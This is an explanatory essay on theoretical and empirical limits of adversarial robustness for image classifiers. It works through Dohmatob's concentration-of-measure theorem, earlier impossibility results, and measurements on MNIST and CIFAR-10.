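Dohmatob's theorem replaces the Gaussian with any distribution μ that satisfies *Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality*. This inequality compares two ways of measuring how far another distribution ν is from μ.

- The *Wasserstein distance* W₂(ν, μ) treats probability as sand. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the sand has to travel to turn μ into ν.
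- The *relative entropy* KL(ν‖μ) takes no account of distance. It is the average, over inputs drawn from ν, of the logarithm of how much more probable they are under ν than under μ.

The condition is that for every ν,

$$W_2(\nu,\mu) \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}$$

for some fixed number σ. In words, if ν is not too different from μ in its probabilities, the sand doesn't have far to go. A standard Gaussian satisfies this with σ = 1 in any number of dimensions. Shifting it by a distance a gives W₂ = a and a relative entropy of a²/2, so both sides equal a.

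Other distributions that qualify include:

- a Gaussian with unequal or correlated coordinates, where σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation;
- the uniform distribution on a p-dimensional sphere of radius r, with σ = r/√(p − 1);
- any density whose logarithm curves downward, in every direction, at least as sharply as that of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ;
- the result of applying a map to any of these, if the map stretches distances by at most a factor L, with Lσ in place of σ.

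A class made of two separate clusters does not qualify. Suppose that half of its inputs lie in each cluster and the gap is D. Moving a small share t of the probability across the gap gives a W₂ of at least D√t. The relative entropy is only about 2t², so the right side is about 2σt. For small enough t the left side is larger, whatever σ is. The theorem's conclusion can fail for such a class too, because if all of the errors fill one small cluster, enlarging the error set gains nothing until ε is as large as the gap. (Dohmatob counts Tsipras and colleagues' problem as a special case, but its strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, splits each class in just this way.)

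### The theorem and its proof

Let err be the share of class-k inputs that h gets wrong, and suppose that err is above zero and the class satisfies the condition with some σ. The critical size is

$$\epsilon^{*} = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\mathrm{err})}$$

with the natural logarithm. For an attacker who can move inputs by ε ≥ ε*,

$$\text{robust accuracy on class } k \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\epsilon-\epsilon^{*})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

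With err = 1% and σ = 1, the critical size is about 3.03. Two units further on, at 5.03, robust accuracy is at most exp(−2), or 13.5%. At twice the critical size it is at most 1%, the same as the original error rate. If the class is known to be Gaussian, the isoperimetric inequality gives a much lower limit:

| Size of the change | Limit on robust accuracy from Dohmatob's theorem | Exact limit for a standard Gaussian class |
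|---|---|---|
| 3.03 | 99% (the ordinary accuracy) | 24% |
| 5.03 | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| 6.07 | 1% | 0.01% |

The proof, which goes back to the mathematician Katalin Marton, is short enough to give in full:

1. Keep only the class-k inputs that h gets wrong. The relative entropy between this distribution and the whole class is log(1/err), so by the condition the Wasserstein distance between them is at most ε*.
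2. Let s be the share of the class that is safe from the attacker, and keep only those inputs. In the same way, their distance from the whole class is at most σ√(2 log(1/s)).
3. Every safe input is at least ε away from every error, so the two distributions are at least ε apart. Going from one to the other by way of the whole class can't be shorter than going directly, which gives

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \epsilon^{*} + \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/s)}.$$

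Solving for s gives the theorem. Integrating the bound over ε also shows that the average distance from a class-k input to the nearest error is at most ε* + σ√(π/2), or about 4.29 in the example. (The published formula for this average lacks the 2 under the first square root. This looks like a slip, since the proof has it.)

A more accurate classifier has a larger critical size, but the logarithm makes the gain very slow. Doubling the critical size from 3.03 to 6.07 requires reducing the error from 1% to one in 100 million.

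### Changes to every coordinate

The theorem measures a change by its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Attacks on images more often limit the change to each pixel. For these, Dohmatob states a corollary in which the critical size is smaller by a factor of √p:

$$\epsilon^{*}_{\infty} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\mathrm{err})}{p}}$$

For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, this is 3.03/28, or about 0.11, again with σ = 1 and an error of 1%.

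The corollary isn't true of every classifier. A change of 0.11 in each of 784 coordinates has a length of 3.03, but the proof requires the converse, that an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to 0.11 can make every change of length 3.03. The attacker can't, because some of those changes put the whole 3.03 into one coordinate.

A counterexample is a standard Gaussian class in 784 dimensions with a classifier that errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.18, the corollary implies that robust accuracy is at most 13.5%. But only the first coordinate affects whether this classifier errs, and raising it by 0.18 leaves robust accuracy at 98.4%.

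Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that, for a standard Gaussian class when the change to each coordinate is limited, the error set that grows least is a half-space that depends on a single coordinate, as in the counterexample. This minimum growth is therefore the same however many other coordinates there are. In 784 dimensions, an error set that covers 5% of the class can cover as little as 26% after growing by 1 in every coordinate, whereas the corollary implies that it would cover practically all of the class.

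The smaller critical size does apply to classifiers that rely on many coordinates about equally. Suppose a classifier errs when the average of all 784 coordinates exceeds 0.083. Its error is again 1%, but an attacker who adds 0.083 to every coordinate raises it to 50%. The classifier that averages Tsipras and colleagues' faint features is vulnerable for the same reason. For classifiers in general, the original theorem also limits robust accuracy under per-coordinate changes, with a critical size of 3.03, because an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to 3.03 can make any change of length 3.03.

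### What sigma means for images

Dohmatob describes σ as the natural noise level of the class. For a Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in the direction in which the inputs vary most, which can be far larger than the standard deviation of any one pixel.

Suppose pictures have 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of each pixel is 0.1. If the pixels vary independently, like static on a screen, σ is 0.1. The critical size at 1% error is then 0.30, which is only 0.011 per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly. If all the pixels brighten and darken together, σ is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and the critical size is 8.5, or 0.30 per pixel. Nobody would notice the first change, but the second could turn a dark grey picture light grey.

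Pixels in real pictures do vary together. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found that MNIST digits vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. They placed a hypothetical 1% error set far out in one of those directions, and its average distance from the digits was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. So "the natural noise level" may be a large change by the standards of research on adversarial examples, and a theorem that applies only to changes a few times that size may have little to do with the invisible changes that fool ordinary networks.

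### Four earlier theorems

Four groups published related results in 2018. They made different assumptions about the inputs and counted errors differently.

Gilmer and colleagues, who included Ian Goodfellow, studied two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. A perfect rule exists, since it only has to measure the distance from the centre. The theorem covers every other rule: if a classifier is right about a share q of the inner sphere, in n dimensions, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

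$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability q. The slowest-growing set on a sphere is a round cap. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of just 0.10 above the equator, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network on 50 million points from the two spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points, yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For networks whose error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum despite large differences in size and design, so on this problem a network has to make fewer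 errors to become more robust.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator turns a list of d independent Gaussian numbers into a picture, and moving the list by some distance moves the picture by at most L times as much. If the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures whose predicted class changes within a distance η is at least

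$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If images are scaled so that their Euclidean norm is typically about √d, a change of 2L is small by comparison when d is large and L is not.

Because this theorem is about changes of prediction, it applies even to perfect classifiers and to people. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision resists small changes, no smooth generator with very many inputs can describe natural images. They also fitted a generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10. Their bound implied that for a quarter of the pictures, a change of at most 10% of a typical picture's length alters the prediction. Changes of less than 1% were enough for the networks they tested, including an adversarially trained one, so the geometry explained only a small part of the networks' vulnerability.

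Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked with the cube of all pictures whose n pixels lie between 0 and 1. They assumed a limit U on how densely the inputs of a class may crowd together, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If a classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube, then the share of its inputs that are misclassified, or that an attacker can get misclassified with a change of length ε, is at least

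$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

(This is the form in which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the bound. They also found real image classes to be more tightly confined than such theorems usually assume.)

The strength of the bound depends on U. For a class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U is 10, and at ε = 1 at most 7% of the inputs are safe. If the class instead occupies half the range of each of 784 pixels, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the bound is trivial until ε reaches about 13, nearly half the length of the cube's diagonal.

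Shafahi and colleagues also showed that extra dimensions alone do not reduce robustness. Replacing each pixel of every MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged once distances are scaled by b. When the change to each pixel is limited separately, they obtained only weak bounds, but they argued that these probably can't be improved much because some sets in the cube grow that slowly.

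*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) contains the most general of the four results. It covers every concentrated distribution and every way of measuring distance, including the number of components that an attacker changes. If an input consists of n independent components, an attacker can almost always cause an error by changing a number of them proportional to √n. For example, by a bound that Shafahi and colleagues give for the cube, if images have 10,000 independent pixels and the classifier has an error of 1%, an attacker can cause an error on 99% of inputs by changing about 300 pixels.

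A training set is also a list of independent draws. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this to prove that if a learner already has some chance of failing on a chosen input, an attacker can make that failure likely by replacing roughly √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones.

Dohmatob presents his theorem as a generalisation of the results for spheres, generators and the cube. The uniform distribution on the cube, for instance, is the image of a Gaussian under a map with L = 1/√(2π), so σ is about 0.4. But the results from Fawzi's and Shafahi's groups also apply to perfect classifiers, which his theorem does not cover. Both groups enlarged the whole region that a classifier assigns to the other classes, which makes up at least half of the space even if the classifier is perfect. Dohmatob's theorem starts from the inputs of the class that the classifier gets wrong, and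 a perfect classifier has none.

### Dohmatob's experiments

Dohmatob tested the per-coordinate version on simulated and real data. In the simulation, each input had 1,000 coordinates (10,000 according to the graph's caption), which were independent Gaussians with a positive mean for one class and a negative mean for the other. The inputs had no strong feature. A small network learned to separate the classes, and an attacker then changed every coordinate by up to ε. Robust accuracy fell slowly, then very fast once ε passed the predicted critical size. At twice that size, robust accuracy was below the network's original error rate.

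On MNIST, a network with an ordinary accuracy of 98% showed a similar pattern, with accuracy declining slowly and then falling steeply to chance. Dohmatob took this as a sign that the theorem may apply more widely than he could prove, but said firmer conclusions would need a larger study.

In the simulation, every coordinate is equally informative, so an accurate classifier should rely on all of them about equally, and the corollary is roughly right for such classifiers. The MNIST result is weaker evidence because any network will fail if the permitted change is large enough, and a steep fall in one ordinarily trained network's accuracy doesn't show that a more robust network's accuracy would fall at the same point.

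### Perfect classifiers and changed labels

For a perfect classifier, err is zero and the critical size is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit. Perfect classifiers can occur in practice, at least on artificial problems. With unlimited training data, one of Gilmer and colleagues' simpler networks learned to separate the two spheres perfectly, and no adversarial examples remained on either sphere.

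*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) describes the 2019 theorem as one of several that derive vulnerability from ordinary test error, and gives bounds that also hold for classifiers with no test error. Suppose that two classes are equally common, and that one can pair off a share s of the inputs in each class with inputs in the other, with partners at most ε apart. An attacker can move one partner onto the other, and no classifier can then be right about both, so every classifier has a robust error of at least s/2. On the concentric spheres, an attacker with ε = 0.3 can move any point straight from one sphere to the other. Then s is 1, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2, and the rule with no test error has a robust error of 1.

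The flawless rule correctly classifies each moved point by the sphere it is now on, so its outputs are errors only when judged against the original labels. The 2019 theorem also measures error against the original labels, so it too may count a perturbation that changes a point's true label as a successful attack.

This objection matters mainly when the classes overlap. If every input has a single correct class, we can apply the proof to only the inputs in class k that h gets wrong, because the proof works for any set of errors. This set has the same probability, err, and every point the attacker needs truly belongs to class k, so the same bound applies to the true-label robust error. Mahloujifar and colleagues counted true-label errors from the start.

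If the classes overlap, the objection is serious. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with a mean of 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The best possible classifier uses the sign of the input and errs 16% of the time, so the critical size is 1.92. A change of this size moves a typical member of the first class from 1 to −0.92. An input of −0.92 is about six times as likely to come from the second class, so a well-informed observer would also assign it to that class.

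### The name "no free lunch"

Dohmatob called the result the "Strong No Free Lunch Theorem" in the preprint and titled the conference version *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Like Tsipras and colleagues' limit, the theorem differs from Wolpert's in that it fixes the distribution, covers every imperfect classifier and involves no average over datasets. However, applying it requires checking its condition on the inputs.

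The theorem also allows learners to differ in robustness. Its limit is looser for classifiers with fewer errors, so it allows a learner that is more accurate on a class to be more robust there too. (In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the limit on robustness falls as ordinary accuracy rises.) Even two classifiers with the same error rate can differ greatly in robustness. With a Gaussian class, a classifier that puts all its errors in a distant half-space is as robust as the isoperimetric inequality allows, while one that scatters the same number of errors among the typical inputs may fail after a tiny change.

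In his conference slides, Dohmatob wrote that robustness is "impossible in general", but also that the result is compatible with work on defences and only limits how much robustness they can guarantee. The second description fits the theorem better. The theorem does not cover fully accurate classifiers, so it leaves open Goodfellow and Papernot's question about them. For all other classifiers, it sets a maximum robustness that depends on σ. Whether that maximum is low enough to matter for photographs depends on how the photographs in each class vary.

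## Do real images meet the assumptions of the impossibility theorems?

Dohmatob's condition is an inequality that has to hold for every distribution ν, so no finite set of photographs can confirm it. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, notes that even the MNIST digits may not satisfy it. But researchers can test the theorem's prediction that, if σ is small, any set containing 1% of the images will include nearly all of them after a small enlargement. Finding one such set that grows slowly is enough to refute this.

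### Searching for an error set that grows slowly

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for sets of images that grow slowly when expanded to include everything within ε, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and SVHN (house numbers). They counted errors by true labels, so a classifier's robust error is the share of images within ε of an image it misclassifies. The slowest possible growth from a set containing a given share of images therefore limits the robustness of every classifier with at least that error rate.

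Nobody can examine every set. For attackers who may change each pixel value by up to ε, Mahloujifar and colleagues considered only error sets that consist of everything outside a number T of boxes:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the most tightly packed ones.
2. Sort these into T clusters, and draw the smallest box around each cluster's centre that contains the whole cluster.
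3. Widen every box by ε on each side. Everything outside the widened boxes is the error set.
4. Enlarge the error set by ε. It now reaches the original boxes, so the robust error is the share of images outside those.
5. Adjust the number of images kept in step 1 until the error set has the required size.

The boxes keep errors away from dense clusters, because an error set that touched one would quickly spread through it. The results on test images, with brightness running from 0 to 1, include:

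| Images | Largest change to each value | Size of the error set | Size after enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8 on the 0–255 scale) | 5.9% | 18.1% |

Concentration doesn't rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error of 5.9% and a robust error of 18.1%. The best robust classifier of the time had an ordinary error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53.0%. When Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for an error set of about 12.7%, they found one of 14.2% with a robust error of 29.2%, almost 24 points lower than the classifier's. On MNIST the gap was small, with a robust error of 10.7% for a trained network and 8.3% for the set found by the search.

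They also measured changes by straight-line length, using error sets made of balls. An MNIST set of 1.07% grew to only 10.1% after an enlargement of 4.74. In a standard Gaussian, it would have grown to about 99%. A Gaussian grows as slowly as the MNIST set only if its standard deviation in the widest direction is about 4.6, and Dohmatob's critical size at 1% error would then be about 14. That is half the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one. (This is only a rough comparison, since Dohmatob's theorem treats each class separately and the search covered all ten digits together.)

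A search like this can only show that concentration is weak, because a better search might find a set that grows even more slowly. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that their estimate approaches the true value as the number of boxes and images increases. But the theorem as stated requires at least T⁴ images for T boxes. They used 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, which would require 2.56 million images, and the training set has 50,000. They add that T² images could be enough, with slower convergence. The search also overfitted somewhat, since the chosen error set grew to 13.7% on training images and 18.1% on test images.

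### Error sets made of doubtful images

Prescott and colleagues later found slower growth by searching among half-spaces instead of boxes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) reports that this kind of search gives a limit of about 90% on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy for classifiers with an ordinary error of at least 8%, so an error set of 8% grows to only about 10%.

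Zhang and Evans doubt that any learner would produce such a classifier. The search does not use labels, so shuffling them would not change the set it returns. For two overlapping Gaussian classes, they proved that the slowest-growing set is a half-space far out on one side, where every input clearly belongs to one class. A trained classifier would get those inputs right and make its mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

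To find more realistic error sets, they used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. The *label uncertainty* of a photograph is

$$1 - (\text{share who chose the official label}) + (\text{share who chose the most popular other label}).$$

If 70% of people choose the official label "cat" for a photograph and 25% choose "dog", its uncertainty is 0.55. The uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. It averaged below 0.1 over all test photographs, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over those that leading robust classifiers got wrong.

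Zhang and Evans then searched only among error sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. The limit on robust accuracy fell from 90% to about 82%, still well above the 66% of the best classifier at the time. This limit applies only to classifiers that have an ordinary error of at least 8% and make their mistakes mainly on doubtful photographs. The search was again heuristic, so the true limit may be higher even for those classifiers.

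Photographs with uncertain labels account for few of the successful attacks. When Zhang and Evans let one robust classifier abstain on the 2% of photographs with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen by 1.2 points if the classifier had failed on every photograph it skipped, so most of those photographs had been failures. Attacks still succeeded on about 40% of the rest.

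### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether images of different classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. If any two images from different classes are at least 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each pixel value by less than ε can't turn them into the same picture.

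| Images | Usual ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three duplicate or very noisy examples among 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet also had a handful.

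If the same distances hold for all images that can occur, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacked CIFAR-10 photograph is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the attack doesn't change its classification. But this classifier requires every possible image of each class. A version that uses only the training images may give different answers, and the proof doesn't show how to learn the right ones.

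Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on images is not intrinsic. They acknowledge that they measured only the sampled images, but argue that closer pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. They also point out that Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem lacks this separation between classes, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

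However, a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would pass the same test. With 1,000 faint features, the attacker changes each feature by about 0.19, so inputs from different classes need to be twice that, or 0.38, apart. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from the problem, the closest two from different classes would typically be about 3.3 apart. This is because two inputs count as far apart if they differ enough in just one feature, and they nearly always do when there are 1,000 noisy features. Yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict in that problem, so the distances between sampled images can't rule out a conflict on real images.

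Separation between classes would not by itself make robust learning easy. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that, for a family of well-separated problems, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with the number of dimensions, while the number needed for ordinary learning does not.

Yang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that generalization is a large part of the difficulty. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 93% on training photographs and 44% on test photographs. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, to a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Robust test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. These figures come from a fairly weak ten-step attack.

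### Classes in small regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robust classifiers require data of a special kind. Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and that some classifier has a robust error of at most δ against changes of length ε. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). (Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. It means that the inputs crowd into a small volume.)

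A safe input must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, but in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. Even if the classifier assigned the whole unit ball to one class, the points at least 0.1 from the edge would form a ball of radius 0.9. For CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, that smaller ball has only 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, of the unit ball's volume.

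Pal and colleagues also limit how much the classes overlap, because two classes could occupy the same small region. If each class has all but a share δ of its probability in its own region, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' regions, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. Yang and colleagues' separated classes are the case where δ and γ are both zero.

An example on a sphere shows how such data avoid the impossibility theorems. Class 1 lies within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point P, with all distances from P up to 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' bound depends on a class's maximum density, and because class 1 has unlimited density at P, the bound gives no useful limit for that class. A classifier that separates the classes at the edge of class 1 makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. An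 attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 succeeds on the outermost tenth of class 1 and, in high dimensions, on almost none of class 2. If the classes are equally common, the robust error is about 5%.

Pal and colleagues suggest that photographs are also concentrated in small regions of the space of possible images, because people recognise them reliably despite small changes. That seems plausible, but their theorem gives no general method for finding those regions. They do construct a classifier for data near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces, and on MNIST it is provably robust to some changes that a standard certification method doesn't cover.

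### Robust accuracy in 2026

On ImageNet, the most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026 has a robust accuracy of 62.1% against changes of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, and correctly classifies 78.8% of unaltered photographs. Neither Mahloujifar and colleagues nor Zhang and Evans measured a limit for ImageNet, but for CIFAR-10 the limits compare as follows with Bunzel's most robust classifier:

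| CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8 | Ordinary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 5.9% | 81.9% |
| Limit without a condition on labels (Zhang and Evans) | at least 8% | 90% |
| Limit with label uncertainty of at least 0.17 (Zhang and Evans) | at least 8% | 82% |
| Most robust classifier (Bunzel) | 6.4% | 75.3% |

The true gap is probably wider than the table shows, because a better search can only raise the limits and a stronger attack can only lower the classifier's score. Concentration of measure therefore explains only part of the remaining failures.

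A classifier's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier uses an add-on for trained networks introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024), which reports a robust accuracy of 78.2% for the classifier against a standard 50-step attack. Its robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, is 75.3%. Some defences can make standard attacks fail without making the network robust. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a final layer that compares an image with typical examples of each class, and warns that the layer's abrupt internal changes can have this effect. Wang therefore also attacks substitute networks without the abrupt changes and tests whether the resulting images fool the original.

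### Scaling laws for robustness

The leading CIFAR-10 classifier is the network from Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run, with the add-on attached. The curves in their scaling study came from eight smaller sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million adjustable parameters, and from artificial images of varying quality. One of the curves was

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

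where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss combines performance on unaltered and attacked images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and E is the loss that remains. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. With good images, the best use of extra computing power is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

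The curves indicated that the previous best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

E stays above zero even with perfect artificial images and unlimited computing power, so the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Coming close to that limit would take 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This is a long extrapolation, since the study's largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many. The limit also applies only to this type of network and training. The add-on has since raised the same network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% without increasing its scale.

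### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues wondered whether the ceiling came from the images themselves. They took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network, and had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the attacked versions. On average, the three people were right about 64% of them. If they were also right about the other 7,371 test images, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.3%.

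An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of another class. The rest no longer clearly showed the original class.

The match between the two figures near 90% is suggestive but may be a coincidence. The 90.5% figure doesn't measure human robustness, because the sample of people was tiny and the attack targeted the network, not them. The people also misclassified more than a tenth of the original images, so some of these images were probably doubtful before the attack. AutoAttack would also have produced different images for a different network.

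The invalid images also show a limit of Yang and colleagues' measurements. The closest CIFAR-10 training photographs from different classes differ by 54 on the 0–255 scale in at least one colour value. Yet changing each value by at most 8 can turn a photograph labelled "horse" into one that people no longer call a horse. The altered picture is not in the dataset, so the distances between photographs in the dataset don't show which class it belongs to. The nearest-class classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would still label it "horse", and the benchmark would count that as correct.

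Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. The network's new score may be too high, though, because AutoAttack supplied only one altered version of each photograph. For some of the 727, another permitted change might have fooled the network without misleading people.

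## Small changes that alter the correct answer

A classifier may ignore a small change to its input only if the change does not alter the correct class. Nobody can state that condition as a rule for photographs, so researchers instead set a fixed limit on the size of the change. A change within the limit can still alter the correct class, as when changes of at most 8 made people misread CIFAR-10 photographs.

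Goodfellow and Papernot used small balls on the grounds that people agree about everything inside them, but they expected the true region of constant class to be less regular. An irregular region may have an edge so close to the input on one side that part of the ball lies outside the region. Experiments can test whether the usual balls are small enough, and Papernot later co-authored two papers that did this.

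### Digits that changed class within the limits

The usual attacker looks for a change that alters the classifier's answer but not the correct one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies the reverse, a change that alters the correct class but not the classifier's answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extends the experiments. Both papers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image collection on which classifiers could withstand fairly large changes.

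Their program did not consult any classifier. Given a test digit, say an 8, it worked as follows:

1. Take all the training digits of other classes, and rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly.
2. Find one that is close to the 8, perhaps a 3.
3. Move the 8 towards the 3 as far as the limit allows.

One version changed every pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another could change a pixel by any amount but changed only about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered ones.

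| Permitted change | Share of digits that people put in a new class |
|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.3, program | 21% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.4, program | 37% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.4, by hand | 88% |

(The 55% and 21% seem to count a digit as changed if the most common answer was new. Jacobsen and colleagues also give the number of digits on which at least 70% of people agreed on the same new class, which was 48 and 14 out of 100.)

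Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the digits that the program had successfully changed. These are the rates at which three of them agreed with people about the new class:

| Classifier | A few pixels | At most 0.3 | At most 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained for changes up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

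The order reverses when the models are scored against the original labels. Under standard attacks of up to 0.3, the ordinary network scored 0%, Binary-ABS 77% and the adversarially trained network 92%.

The comparison in the middle column uses only 21 digits, of which the ordinary network got 7 right. The ordinary network in the 2019 paper got none right, so it was no better than the robust ones. In a more convincing second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, and the larger the changes, the less often the networks' labels matched people's. Training against changes of 0.2 gave almost no protection from standard attacks of 0.3 (6% robust accuracy), but it made the network worse than an ordinary one at detecting that a digit had changed class.

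Even a mathematical proof of robustness didn't prevent these errors. One classifier was proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 digits with changes of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people no longer think that label is right.

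A classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white deletes a stroke with brightness 0.4 on a black background, even though a person can see it. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become the same picture after rounding. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that rounding makes robustness easy on MNIST, so some of that robustness may come from discarding strokes that matter.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

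A classifier can ignore changes that alter the correct answer without losing accuracy on unaltered images, because images with those changes may never appear in the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues think that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered digits.

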